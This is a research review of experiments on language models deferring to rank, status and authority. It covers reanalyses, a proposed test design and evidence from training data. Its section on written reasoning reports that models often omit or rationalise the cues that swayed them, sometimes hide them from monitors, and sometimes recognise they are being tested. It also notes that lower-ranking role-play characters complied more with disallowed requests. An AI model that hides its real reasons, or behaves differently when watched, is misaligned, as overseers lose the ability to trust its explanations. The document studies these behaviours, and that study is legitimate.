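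## How models defer when they are told their rank

In Lee's scenarios, the model has no rank and decides between two other people. The sergeants in the Air Force study had a rank and a partner who kept disagreeing with them. Barkett put language models in the sergeants' position by giving them ranks and showing them each other's answers.

In each trial, two models read the same IMDB film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each model then received an introduction to its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. Every trial used fresh copies of the models, so no pair had any history together.

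In some pairs, both models were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. In others, GPT-4.1-nano worked with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. Where the ranks differed, an opening prompt made one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Barkett counted a model as deferring if its final rating moved more than .01 towards its partner's first rating. The table shows the results from about 500 trials per condition.

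| First model | Second model | First model deferred | Second model deferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
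| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, no rank given | GPT-3.5-turbo, no rank given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

Barkett concludes that ranks create a hierarchy between equally capable models but that differences in capability override the effect of rank. When GPT-3.5-turbo was the senior model, it deferred only slightly less than its partner, so reversing the ranks removed the original hierarchy but created little hierarchy in the opposite direction.

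The main evidence for an effect of capability is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 77.9% of trials at equal rank, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred to a copy of itself in only 44.1%. Barkett suggests that a weaker model has good reason to treat a stronger model's disagreement as a sign of its own error. If that explained the difference, GPT-4.1-nano should have deferred much less to its weaker partner, but it deferred in 75.7% of trials, almost as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. The models also had little chance to work out which was stronger, because none of the prompts printed in the thesis names the partner's model and each model saw only a single number from its partner.

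### How often did the models disagree?

A likelier explanation is how Barkett counted deference. The stay rate in the human experiments covers only disagreements, most of which the experimenter staged. Barkett's thesis defines the deference rate as a share of all trials, and the models gave their own first ratings. If both models rate a review .85, neither can move towards the other, and the trial counts as no deference. Two copies of the same model probably agree more often than two different models do, so they would have lower deference rates even if they responded to disagreement in the same way.

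Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured responses to agreement and disagreement separately. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then passed on an answer from a fictional adviser. When Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, could see its own first answer, it changed that answer in 39.2% of the trials in which the adviser disagreed, and never when the adviser agreed or gave no answer. Pooling equal numbers of agreements and disagreements would have halved the rate to 19.6%, even though the model's response to disagreement was the same.

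Barkett doesn't discuss this problem or report how often the first ratings matched. The following inference is based on the published figures, and Barkett might not accept it.

For two copies of equal rank, the gap in deference was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0. If the copies had moved independently, about 500 trials would have given an interval of roughly 6 points either side. Barkett's narrower interval means that the copies either both moved or both stayed put in about 98% of trials. They shared no memory, and neither saw the other's final rating before giving its own, so something about the trial must have determined what both did. The obvious candidate is whether their first ratings differed.

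For the other conditions, the same calculation estimates how often at least one model moved and how often each model moved in those trials.

| First model | Second model | At least one moved | First model's share of these | Second model's share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 44% | 96% | 99% |
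| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 78% | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal rank | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, no rank given | GPT-3.5-turbo, no rank given | 77% | 98% | 98% |

If these estimates are about right, the effect of capability disappears. At equal rank, GPT-3.5-turbo moved in nearly all of these trials, and so did GPT-4.1-nano when paired with a copy of itself. The two kinds of pair differed in how often there was a different position to move towards.

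The junior's deference rate was 59.2%, compared with 44.1% at equal rank, but its low rank may not explain the increase. At equal rank, it already changed its rating in almost every case where either copy did, so the junior prompt could add very little. Barkett assigned the ranks before the first rating, so the "senior expert" and "junior trainee" worked from different prompts and probably gave identical ratings less often than two copies with the same prompt. Fewer identical ratings would raise the junior's rate without making it any more deferential.

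Seniority still had a large effect on one model. GPT-4.1-nano moved in fewer than half of these trials when the prompt made it the senior, whichever partner it had, and in nearly all of them otherwise. Barkett also found that high rank reduced deference more than low rank increased it, and calls this the most striking result. But GPT-3.5-turbo moved in 96% of these trials even when it was the senior. Barkett attributes this to an implicit sense of being the weaker model, which it couldn't set aside. It may instead have been less sensitive to the prompt. Testing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with different ranks would help to decide between these explanations, but Barkett didn't do this.

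The estimates leave out any trials in which the first ratings differed but neither model changed its rating, perhaps because the difference was tiny. If there were many such trials, the true shares are lower than the table suggests, and capability could still have some effect. Counting all the trials in which the first ratings differed would show how many were left out.

The high shares also don't mean that these models are far more deferential than the sergeants, who gave way in about a fifth to a quarter of disagreements. A sergeant had to switch answers from black to white, while a model could give way by moving its rating from .80 to .82. Moving toward the other rating is also usually sensible, since the average of two equally good ratings tends to be more accurate than either alone.

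### Rank or instruction?

When told it was the senior, GPT-4.1-nano could have resisted deferring because of its status or, as Barkett argues, because it treated the prompt's statement of whose judgement takes precedence as an instruction.

In Barkett's pilot study, the models learned only about credentials and expertise, much as people do in the human experiments. The gap in deference was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = .23). After Barkett rewrote the prompts to assign roles and specify whose judgement took priority, the gap was 35 points.

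The pilot is good evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence that credentials don't. Rank alone changed the sergeants' stay rate by .06, which was also not statistically significant. The two measures differ, so the match in size means little, but the pilot can't rule out a gap of 6 points, so it can't rule out an effect of the size found in people.

Barkett goes further and concludes that language models lack the human tendency to carry status from one domain into another. The experiment couldn't have shown this, because the senior was an expert in the task itself, judging the sentiment of texts. Barkett chose this deliberately to test a stronger form of the effect, but skill at the task is a specific status characteristic. Testing whether models carry status across domains would require a diffuse one, such as military rank, which has no bearing on the sentiment of film reviews.

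The prompts may still have included one diffuse characteristic, the partner's gender. The printed introduction has a slot for it, next to those for education, experience and institution. Barkett writes that the study avoided demographic manipulations, and he reports no results by gender, so gender presumably wasn't meant to vary.

For the same reason, Barkett's suggestion that models are less susceptible than people to arbitrary hierarchies has little support. The peer-review experiments are more relevant to that question, and they give more cause for concern because a university's name changed the score of an identical paper.

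Barkett also cautions that both models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the 1972 experiment and others like it. A model given the junior role may therefore have learned from these accounts how juniors are expected to behave.

### Principals and teachers

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, assigned models roles rather than telling them whose judgement comes first. The 14 pairs of roles included principal and teacher, justice and lawyer, head chef and sous chef, and lead developer and junior developer. Each role had a short persona, such as a middle school teacher who enjoys finding creative ways to teach maths. Three human annotators checked the personas and on average saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

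Six models then acted out conversations of up to 15 turns. The researchers looked at two stylistic features associated with rank in people, and two kinds of influence.

Earlier research on small groups found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members. GPT-4.1 clearly reproduced this pattern. Words like "I" and "my" made up 2.32% of what its lower-ranking characters said and 1.66% of what its higher-ranking characters said, while words like "we" and "our" made up 2.94% and 3.66%, respectively. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, the two Llama models showed a much fainter one, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 showed none.

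The other feature is how far speakers adapt to each other's style. For eight kinds of word, such as articles and prepositions, the researchers checked whether a speaker's usage was closer to what is typical of the partner's role than of their own. People of lower rank tend to adapt more. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported the same of the models, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. In the Llama, Qwen and Phi models, both sides adapted on six or seven of the eight kinds of word. In the GPT models, they adapted on about four, roughly what we would expect if style were unrelated to role.

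Persuasion bears more directly on whose answer counts. The researchers took the first two turns of existing dialogues in which one person tries to change another's mind, and had the models continue them. The persuader had the higher-ranking role in half the cases and the lower-ranking role in the rest. GPT-5 then judged whether the listener had been persuaded.

| Model | Lower-ranking persuader succeeded | Higher-ranking persuader succeeded | Gap |
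|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |

The higher-ranking persuader did better in all six models, though never by much. In three models for which Vijjini and colleagues describe the change over time, the gap stayed about the same or shrank slightly between the fifth and fifteenth turns. Lower-ranking characters were also somewhat more likely to comply with requests that models are supposed to refuse.

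Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models resist rank better, since the gap was smaller in the larger Llama. However, their appendix gives a different success rate for the higher-ranking persuader in that model, 22.5% after five turns, which would make the gap 5.6 points, almost the same as in the smaller Llama. It also gives GPT-4.1 a gap of 6.4 points. In the two other families where they compared sizes, the gap fell from 4.7 to 1.8 points in Qwen and from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. The evidence for an effect of size therefore comes mostly from Qwen.

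The cause of the persuasion gap is unclear because the speaker's and listener's ranks always changed together. When a principal does the persuading, the listener is a teacher. As in the Air Force study, nobody faced a partner of equal rank. The teacher may yield because of the principal's rank, but a model playing a principal may also write more forceful arguments after the two fixed opening turns, and a model playing a teacher may be easier for anyone to persuade. More forceful arguments would be consistent with expectation states theory, which predicts that high-status people will speak with more confidence, but they would give the listener a reason to yield other than deference to rank.

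The gap could also come from errors by the judge, GPT-5. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts in about 80% of a sample of conversations. Random errors would make the true gap look smaller. But the roles were often clear from the conversation, and a slight bias toward judging that teachers had given in to principals could produce a gap of a few points.

The researchers also tried to control the effect by defining authority bias in the prompt and asking for a high degree of it, a low degree or none. Asking for none cut GPT-5's persuasion rates to 1.6% for lower-ranking persuaders and 1.8% for higher-ranking ones. Vijjini and colleagues count this as successful control, but the listeners seem to have become hard to persuade at all, because the higher-ranking persuader kept a similar relative advantage (about 1.1 times the other's success rate, compared with 1.2 before). In Llama 3.1 8B,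 the ratio stayed at 1.3. Asking for a high degree didn't widen the gap in any of the three models shown in the main results.

Finally, they compared versions of two models post-trained only on example answers with versions also trained on preferences between answers. The persuasion gap rose only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral 7B and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo 32B. They infer that the effect comes mainly from pretraining and the context of the conversation. But training on example answers is already post-training, so the comparison can't show how the models behaved before it.

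### Three reasons to give way

A model may adopt its partner's answer because it expects the partner to be right, because it is following an instruction in the prompt, or because it is playing a character who would defer. Only the first reason corresponds to a performance expectation in the sociological theory.

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating that expectation. The adviser had no title or authority, only a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and the prompt left the model free to keep its answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, which neither rank nor role can explain.

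Even so, the model deferred to the adviser too easily. On a question with two options, it should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its confidence in its first answer. The researchers hid that first answer from the model and looked for the confidence level at which it switched half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model should switch half the time | Confidence at which it did |
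|---|---|---|
| 50% | .50 | .77 |
| 60% | .60 | .92 |
| 70% | .70 | .96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip, yet the model usually dropped answers it was 70% sure of when such an adviser disagreed. Some deference is therefore a reaction to being contradicted by anyone. Gemma also switched more often when it couldn't see its first answer (85.0% of disagreements across all levels of accuracy) than when it could (39.2%). A raw deference rate mixes these influences with any effect of rank, so isolating the effect of rank requires comparing how often the model defers to different partners.

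Barkett's senior prompt is the clearest example of a prompt that may work as an instruction. If models respond to the instruction rather than the titles, a prompt that gives the trainee's judgement precedence should make the team leader defer. Complying wouldn't be a mistake, because whoever wrote the prompt has already decided how to weigh the two answers. For the same reason, the model's behaviour wouldn't be evidence of which answer it expects to be right.

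Role-play is the explanation that best fits the conversations between principals and teachers. Vijjini told Science News that models copy the dynamics of real conversations as they are trained on more human data. On this view, a model playing a teacher yields because teachers often yield to principals in its training text, not necessarily because it expects the principal to be right.

The models that marked rank most clearly in their speech did not always have the largest persuasion gaps, though we might expect them to if yielding were just part of the performance. GPT-5 had one of the strongest pronoun effects and one of the smallest gaps, while Qwen 2.5 7B had no pronoun effect and one of the largest gaps. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because there are six models and the figures for GPT-4.1 are in doubt. Models could also learn the two habits separately.

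People, too, can give way without changing their minds. Ridgeway and Nakagawa (2017), in *Is Deference the Price of Being Seen as Reasonable?*, ask why low-status members stay in a group and keep deferring when others get most of the esteem. They argue that everyone in a group wants the others to defer to whoever seems most able, since that helps the group succeed. Members therefore put pressure on one another to defer, and each learns roughly what the rest expect. Someone who defers as expected appears to recognise good judgement, so the whole group, not just the person they deferred to, treats them as reasonable and gives them modest respect. Members who refuse to defer risk criticism or rejection.

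Ridgeway and Nakagawa told 188 American adults that they had scored 3 out of 10 on a test of "meaning insight", while their two fictional teammates had scored 6 and 7. The participants then imagined disagreeing with a teammate and rated how the team would see them if they gave way or held out. As predicted, people in the low-status position expected deference to earn them respect. In further experiments, higher-status members did respect low-status members who deferred, and this respect made the low-status members more committed to the group. The low status in the first experiment came from a score on the task itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the same exchange of deference for respect occurs when status comes from gender or race.

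This account makes it harder to infer a belief from a model's deference. Much of the deference in a model's training text may come from people who privately disagreed and wanted to seem reasonable. A model that learned to continue such conversations could make the same concessions even if it has no group whose respect it might earn and has not learned that the senior person is usually right.

To test whether a model defers because it believes its partner, researchers could end the role-play and then ask the model which answer is correct. A model that had come to expect its partner to be right should still give the partner's answer, whereas one that was obeying a prompt or playing a trainee would have no reason to. The model's earlier concession should be hidden when it answers, because Gemma stuck to answers it could see and might defend the concession just because it had made it.

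## How to measure a status ordering in a model

The experiments so far rarely show why a model sides with the higher-ranking of two people. It may treat rank as evidence that the person is right, give weight to rank regardless of who is likely to be right, or follow an instruction in the prompt. A single test that combines parts of those experiments could separate these reasons.

In this version, a surgeon and a cashier disagree about how many people an invented concert hall holds. Surgeons have more prestige, but neither person would learn about concert halls from their job.

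### Building the test

A researcher can start with about 100 pairs of equally plausible claims that no model can look up, such as that a hall holds 250 people and that it holds 280. Showing the model each pair in both orders, without sources, measures its preference before any status cue appears. If the model picks the same number in both orders, the researcher should drop the pair, because a job title is unlikely to change that answer.

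A model might ignore status only because it missed the cue, so it also helps to check that the model understands the material. Schuster and colleagues asked their models to classify invented sources as newspapers, agencies, private persons or social media users, and every model got at least 98% right.

The next step is to attribute one claim to the surgeon and the other to the cashier. Each pair needs four arrangements, because either person can back either number and either number can come first. If the model picks 250 when the surgeon says 250 and 280 when the surgeon says 280, the job titles decided the answer.

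The two people making the conflicting claims should both be someone other than the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that in most of the models it tested, a wrong answer had more influence when a source endorsed it than when the user did. In three models, removing an internal signal associated with sources cut agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, far more than removing the signal associated with users. Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user therefore seem to be partly separate behaviors, and a test of status should measure only the first.

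The experiment can then cross the titles with track records on this kind of question. One condition gives no records. In the other three, both people got 16 of 20 earlier questions right, the surgeon got 16 and the cashier 12, or the cashier got 16 and the surgeon 12. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) made a similar comparison with users, between prompts that gave only a demographic detail, such as race or socioeconomic status, and prompts that also gave an occupation. Adding the occupation generally reduced the differences in the reading level of the answers. If such differences come from missing information, track records should reduce them further, because a track record is stronger evidence of competence than an occupation.

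Two more conditions change what the prompt says about the titles. One states that surgeons and cashiers have been equally accurate on questions like this. It should be worded as a fact, because "ignore their occupations" would test whether the model follows instructions. In the other, half the prompts tell the model to give more weight to the surgeon's judgement, and half tell it to give more weight to the cashier's.

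The final step is to vary the topic. The same two people can disagree about recovery times after an invented operation, the capacity of the hall, or the prices in the shop where the cashier works. If the model uses job titles as clues to competence, the surgeon should have a large lead on the first topic and trail the cashier on the last.

The table shows how four kinds of model would respond to the question about the hall. A real model may combine several of these tendencies.

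| Condition | Status stands in for competence | Residual status effect | Obedience to instructions only | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | Surgeon leads if the model expects surgeons to be more accurate | Surgeon leads | Even | Even |
| Long, equal track records | Even | Surgeon leads | Even | Even |
| Statement that the two jobs are equally accurate | Even | Lead shrinks or disappears | Even | Even |
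| Instruction to favour the cashier | Surgeon's lead remains | Surgeon's lead remains | Cashier leads | Even |

The third row also tests expectation states theory, which predicts that this kind of dissociation will remove the surgeon's lead. If the surgeon still led, the model would be giving the title weight that, according to the theory, people don't give it.

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses by deferring to status requires a second set of questions with known answers, because the hall has no true capacity. In this set, the surgeon backs the right claim half the time. Suppose a model picks the right claim 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't attribute the claims to anyone. If it always follows the surgeon once the titles appear, its accuracy falls to 50%, because it relies on the title instead of what it knows.

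Mammen and colleagues used a set like this, made up of exam questions. Besides accuracy, they recorded how often the model kept its original answer and how confident it was. On medical licensing questions, their version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its answer 80% of the time when a first-year student endorsed a wrong option, but 39% when a physician did. It also became more confident after the physician's wrong endorsement and less confident after the student's. An accuracy score alone would not show this change in confidence, which could matter to someone deciding whether to check the answer.

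### A worked example

The counts below are invented. They show how often a model chose the surgeon's claim about the hall. Each condition uses 100 pairs in four arrangements.

| Track records | Surgeon's claim first | Surgeon's claim second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Equal (16 of 20 each) | 134 of 200 | 95 of 200 |
| Surgeon better (16 against 12) | 172 of 200 | 146 of 200 |
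| Cashier better (16 against 12) | 80 of 200 | 46 of 200 |

Without records, the odds that the model chooses the surgeon's claim are 154 to 46, or 3.35, when it comes first, and 120 to 80, or 1.5, when it comes second. The square root of their product is 2.24, which is the effect of the titles with position bias removed. The same calculation for equal records gives 1.36. Odds are better than source preference for comparing conditions, because a strong position bias can hide source preference.

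A logistic model estimates all the effects together:

log odds of choosing the first claim = a + b × S + c × D + d × S × R

S is 1 if the surgeon backs the first claim and −1 if the cashier does. D is 1 if the person behind the first claim has the better record, −1 if that person has the worse one, and 0 if the records are equal or missing. R is 1 if the prompt gives records and 0 if it doesn't. The number a measures position bias, b the effect of the titles without records, and c the effect of a better record. The interaction, d, measures how much the titles' effect changes when the prompt gives records.

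For these counts, a is about .40, b is .81, c is 1.11 and d is −.50. The effect of the titles falls from .81 to .30 when the prompt gives records. As an odds ratio, it falls from 2.2 to 1.35 (95% interval about 1.2 to 1.5).

Twenty questions may be too few to outweigh an estimate of reliability based on job title, which could explain this apparent residual status effect. If the model's initial estimate is that surgeons get 75% of such questions right and cashiers 60%, and this estimate counts as much as ten more questions, the model should favour the surgeon by 2 to 1 without records and still by about 1.3 to 1 with equal ones. The invented results are therefore close to what we would expect from a model that uses occupation only as a clue to competence, whether or not its estimate for surgeons is accurate.

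Longer records would settle the question. If each person got 160 of 200 right, the same assumption would justify odds of only 1.04 to 1, so a lead that stayed near 1.35 to 1 would be a status effect that the assumption doesn't explain.

The interval above is too narrow because it treats the four answers about each pair as independent. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) handles the same problem by resampling whole scenarios instead of single answers. Here, we would resample whole pairs of claims, and 100 pairs would probably be too few to distinguish 1.35 from 1.04 with confidence.

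When a language model makes the same choice every time, an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate, because a larger coefficient always fits 200 choices out of 200 better. Lee used Firth's penalty, a correction that keeps the estimates finite but doesn't make them precise. In Llama, for example, the interaction between occupation and medical report was −4.38, with an interval from −7.70 to −1.07. If a model provides answer probabilities, using them instead of its choices mostly avoids this problem.

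### From pairs to a ranking

With more than two occupations, a Bradley-Terry model can turn the results of the pairings into a ranking. It gives each occupation a positive number, its worth, and assumes that

probability that i beats j = worth of i / (worth of i + worth of j)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the surgeon's claim beats a nurse's in 60% of their disagreements and the nurse's beats the cashier's in 60%. If we set the cashier's worth at 1, the nurse's is 1.5 and the surgeon's is 2.25. The predicted rate at which the surgeon beats the cashier is then 69% (2.25 / 3.25), which we can check by pairing the two directly. Unlike a plain ranking, the worths also show how far first place is ahead of second.

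But a Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle. If the cashier beat the surgeon 60% of the time, the best estimate would give all three the same worth. The language model would seem to have no preferences, even though every pairing was lopsided. So the cycles need to be counted first. If the winner of each pairing were random, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle, or about 30 of the 120 groups among ten occupations. Near-ties also produce cycles by chance, so a cycle counts as evidence only if it reappears with new claims. Lee found occasional cycles in pairwise tests and concluded that the rankings were not fully stable.

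Kendall's W measures how closely different models' rankings agree. Suppose three models rank four occupations, and the ranks for each occupation add up to 4, 6, 8 and 12. The average total is 7.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 35. With perfect agreement, the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squared distances would add up to 45. W is 35 / 45, or .78.

A human ranking should not be included when calculating W, because one more ranking among a dozen would hardly change W even if it were completely different. It's better to compare the human ranking with each model's using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among Lee's six models, the average tau between models was .78 for rankings of occupations and .48 for rankings of injuries by urgency. For a fair comparison, people would have to choose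 between the same claims as the models. A survey of occupational prestige wouldn't be a good substitute, since someone can admire surgeons without trusting what they say about concert halls.

### What can go wrong

The surgeon and the cashier differ only in their job titles, but many status cues signal more than one trait. Researchers often vary gender by changing a first name, which may also suggest age, ethnicity and class. When Schuster and colleagues compared men and women, they drew first names from the same age range, kept the stated ages within five years of each other, and printed a marker such as "(F)" after each name.

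The choice of cue can also change the size of the effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide which job applicants to interview. They signalled gender in several ways, including first names, pronouns and explicit words such as "male". Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on how gender was signalled. A test that used only one kind of signal would have missed this variation and made the estimate look more precise than it was.

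When a model refuses to choose between the claims, the refusal should be counted as a third outcome, since excluding refusals would have reversed the sign of Lee's result for Claude. In designs like Barkett's, trials in which the two answers already match should be excluded.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of 15 models. In 11 models, the share of responses with such signs stayed below 5% in every condition, but it reached 14.1% in Kimi K2.6. Excluding these responses barely changed the study's main comparison, which is reassuring, although a model could recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it.

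*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tries to get around this by hiding demographic words in puzzles, to see whether models behave well only when the words are visible. But a puzzle can make the cue harder to use. In one part of the study, models had to say whether a person fitted a description. With the demographic word hidden, Gemini 3 Flash lost information and accepted almost anyone, which shrank the gaps between groups. If a status effect disappeared in a puzzle version of the surgeon test, we would need to check that the model had worked out who the surgeon was.

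Finally, a model's forced choices may not match what it writes freely. Schuster and colleagues used the probabilities of single letters, which can reveal preferences too weak to change the answer. A preference that appears only in those probabilities would matter less to users, who mostly read sentences. A model asked to describe the hall might give both numbers and write that the sources disagree, so part of the test should ask for a short description and record whether it gives 250, 280, both or neither.

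### Asking the model directly

The ranking a model gives when asked whom to trust can differ from the one its choices reveal, although asking is much simpler.

In the 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues described earlier, asking the models directly gave a significantly stronger preference in the same direction 139 times and the opposite preference 38 times. The models also agreed with one another more in what they stated than in what they chose (Kendall's W of .77 versus .59).

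The 139 stronger preferences are to be expected, because a direct question contains only the two sources, while the test prompt also contains tables, numbers and a position for each claim, which can all affect the choice. The 38 reversals are harder to explain this way. Many came from models that had made unusual choices in the test, such as the two that sided with young people over old. When asked directly, these models gave the more common answer. They may have learned the usual opinion about who is credible without learning to apply it to conflicting claims.

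Even two direct questions can give different rankings. When Lee asked Qwen to rank ten patients by urgency, it put a hand injury above ringing in the ear. When only those two patients were competing for treatment, Qwen chose the patient with ringing in the ear in 199 of 200 runs. Stated rankings are useful for choosing which occupations to test, as Lee used them, but they are a poor substitute for the test.

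### Does the written reasoning mention the cue?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they reliably mentioned the surgeon's job whenever it affected their choice, we could detect status effects by reading that reasoning. Most of the evidence on whether they do this comes from experiments that add a line to an exam question saying that a Stanford professor believes a certain answer is right. When the model switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

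In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini disclosed the professor's influence in 47%, 59% and 68% of cases, respectively. The best non-reasoning model did so in 13%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models, which disclosed the influence in 53.9% of 2,034 cases overall. Qwen3.5-27B did so in only 24.2% of its cases.

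These percentages depend heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young's figure of 53.9% comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and sent only the remaining cases to other judges, gave 97.3%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half the cases they didn't clearly present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

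The choice of method changes which cues models appear to disclose least. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cites earlier work in which models disclosed a professor's suggestion more readily than an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Young found the same order with a phrase search but the reverse with the judge, which put the disclosure rate for metadata at 69.9%.

Users may see less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. Across all the hint types Young tested, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers mentioned the hint.

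Even when a model's reasoning mentions a cue, the mention doesn't show how the cue affected the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of a selected set of reasoning texts mentioned the expert. They then ran seven tests to find where in the model the expert's opinion took effect, but none isolated a specific place, so they couldn't check whether the mentions described the real influence. Joswin and colleagues found that models often built a justification for the authority's wrong answer after the fact, which can make a borrowed answer look independent.

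*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A professor's suggestion might lead a model to consider an option it had overlooked, and the argument it then writes down might determine the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to calling every omission deceptive, but the incomplete account is still a problem for detecting status effects because it leaves out the professor's title.

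A professor's opinion is also unusually easy for a model to mention because, unlike gender, race or religion, it is a respectable reason for choosing an answer. In a loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, adding a sentence about an applicant's minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where this changed the decision. It explained the opposite decisions by describing the same debts as too high in one case and manageable in the other. Because the researchers were looking for hidden influences, they discarded any cue that models cited in more than 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. Their results therefore show that models can leave an influential cue out of their explanations, but not how often they do.

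*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence for gender. Three of its authors read 257 pieces of reasoning and found that explicit statements of gender bias were only one of several things that accompanied biased answers, so a search for sexist remarks would have missed many of those answers.

Whether a model acknowledges using a cue can also depend on how the cue reaches it. Gema and colleagues gave models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the models said in their reasoning that they would tailor the answer. All 15 models said so less often when the information came from a software tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. If the same holds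 for job titles, models will be least likely to acknowledge using them when they appear in search results and retrieved documents, where models meet many conflicting sources.

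## What training text could teach a model about whom to believe

A test like the one with the surgeon and the cashier can reveal a ranking of sources, but not where the model got it. Part of it may come from pretraining, where a ranking could help the model predict text in three ways. First, other text agrees with some sources more often than with others, so relying on those sources improves prediction. Second, novels, transcripts and news reports show people deferring to doctors and professors, and a model can learn to predict that deference whether or not the doctor or professor is right. Third, writers quote prestigious sources more, so their names and claims appear more often in the training text. Only agreement with other text ties the ranking directly to something like accuracy.

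### Confirmation

Suppose two newspapers often disagree about people's birth years, and later text agrees with the first newspaper nine times out of ten. In training, a model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. A model that gives each year a probability of .5 has an average penalty of .69. A model that gives the first newspaper's year .9 and the second's .1 has an average penalty of .9 × .105 + .1 × 2.303, or .33. Training therefore teaches the model to favour the first newspaper's years, although nobody has labelled that newspaper as reliable.

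In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. They made up two sets of newspaper names and gave each person two conflicting biographies, one attributed to a newspaper from each set. For some of the people, they added unattributed biographies that supported one version or the other. When these extra biographies supported both sets of newspapers equally, the model favoured neither set on the remaining people. When nine in ten supported the first set, the model favoured that set's claims about the remaining people too. Both sets of names appeared equally often, so familiarity with the names can't explain this preference.

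The model also had preferences that the researchers had not taught it. After training on conflicting biographies in different styles, it favoured the newspaper-style version over the novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Spelling and formality are among the few status cues in writing. During training, a model might therefore learn less from text by people with little schooling.

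The preference for newspaper style over novel style disappeared when both styles received equal confirmation, and it reversed when novel style received nine times as much. So confirmation can create or remove a preference. This doesn't prove that confirmation created the original preference, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model rather than pretraining one.

A reputation can also change how much a model learns from a source's later statements. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on statements about which famous person an alias referred to, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each statement was marked with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. The model also trained on questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers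 always matched the statements from one source and never those from the other.

The model then trained on new statements from both sources, this time without questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The effect was small but clear over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) attributes the effect to the model inferring each source's reliability from earlier training data.

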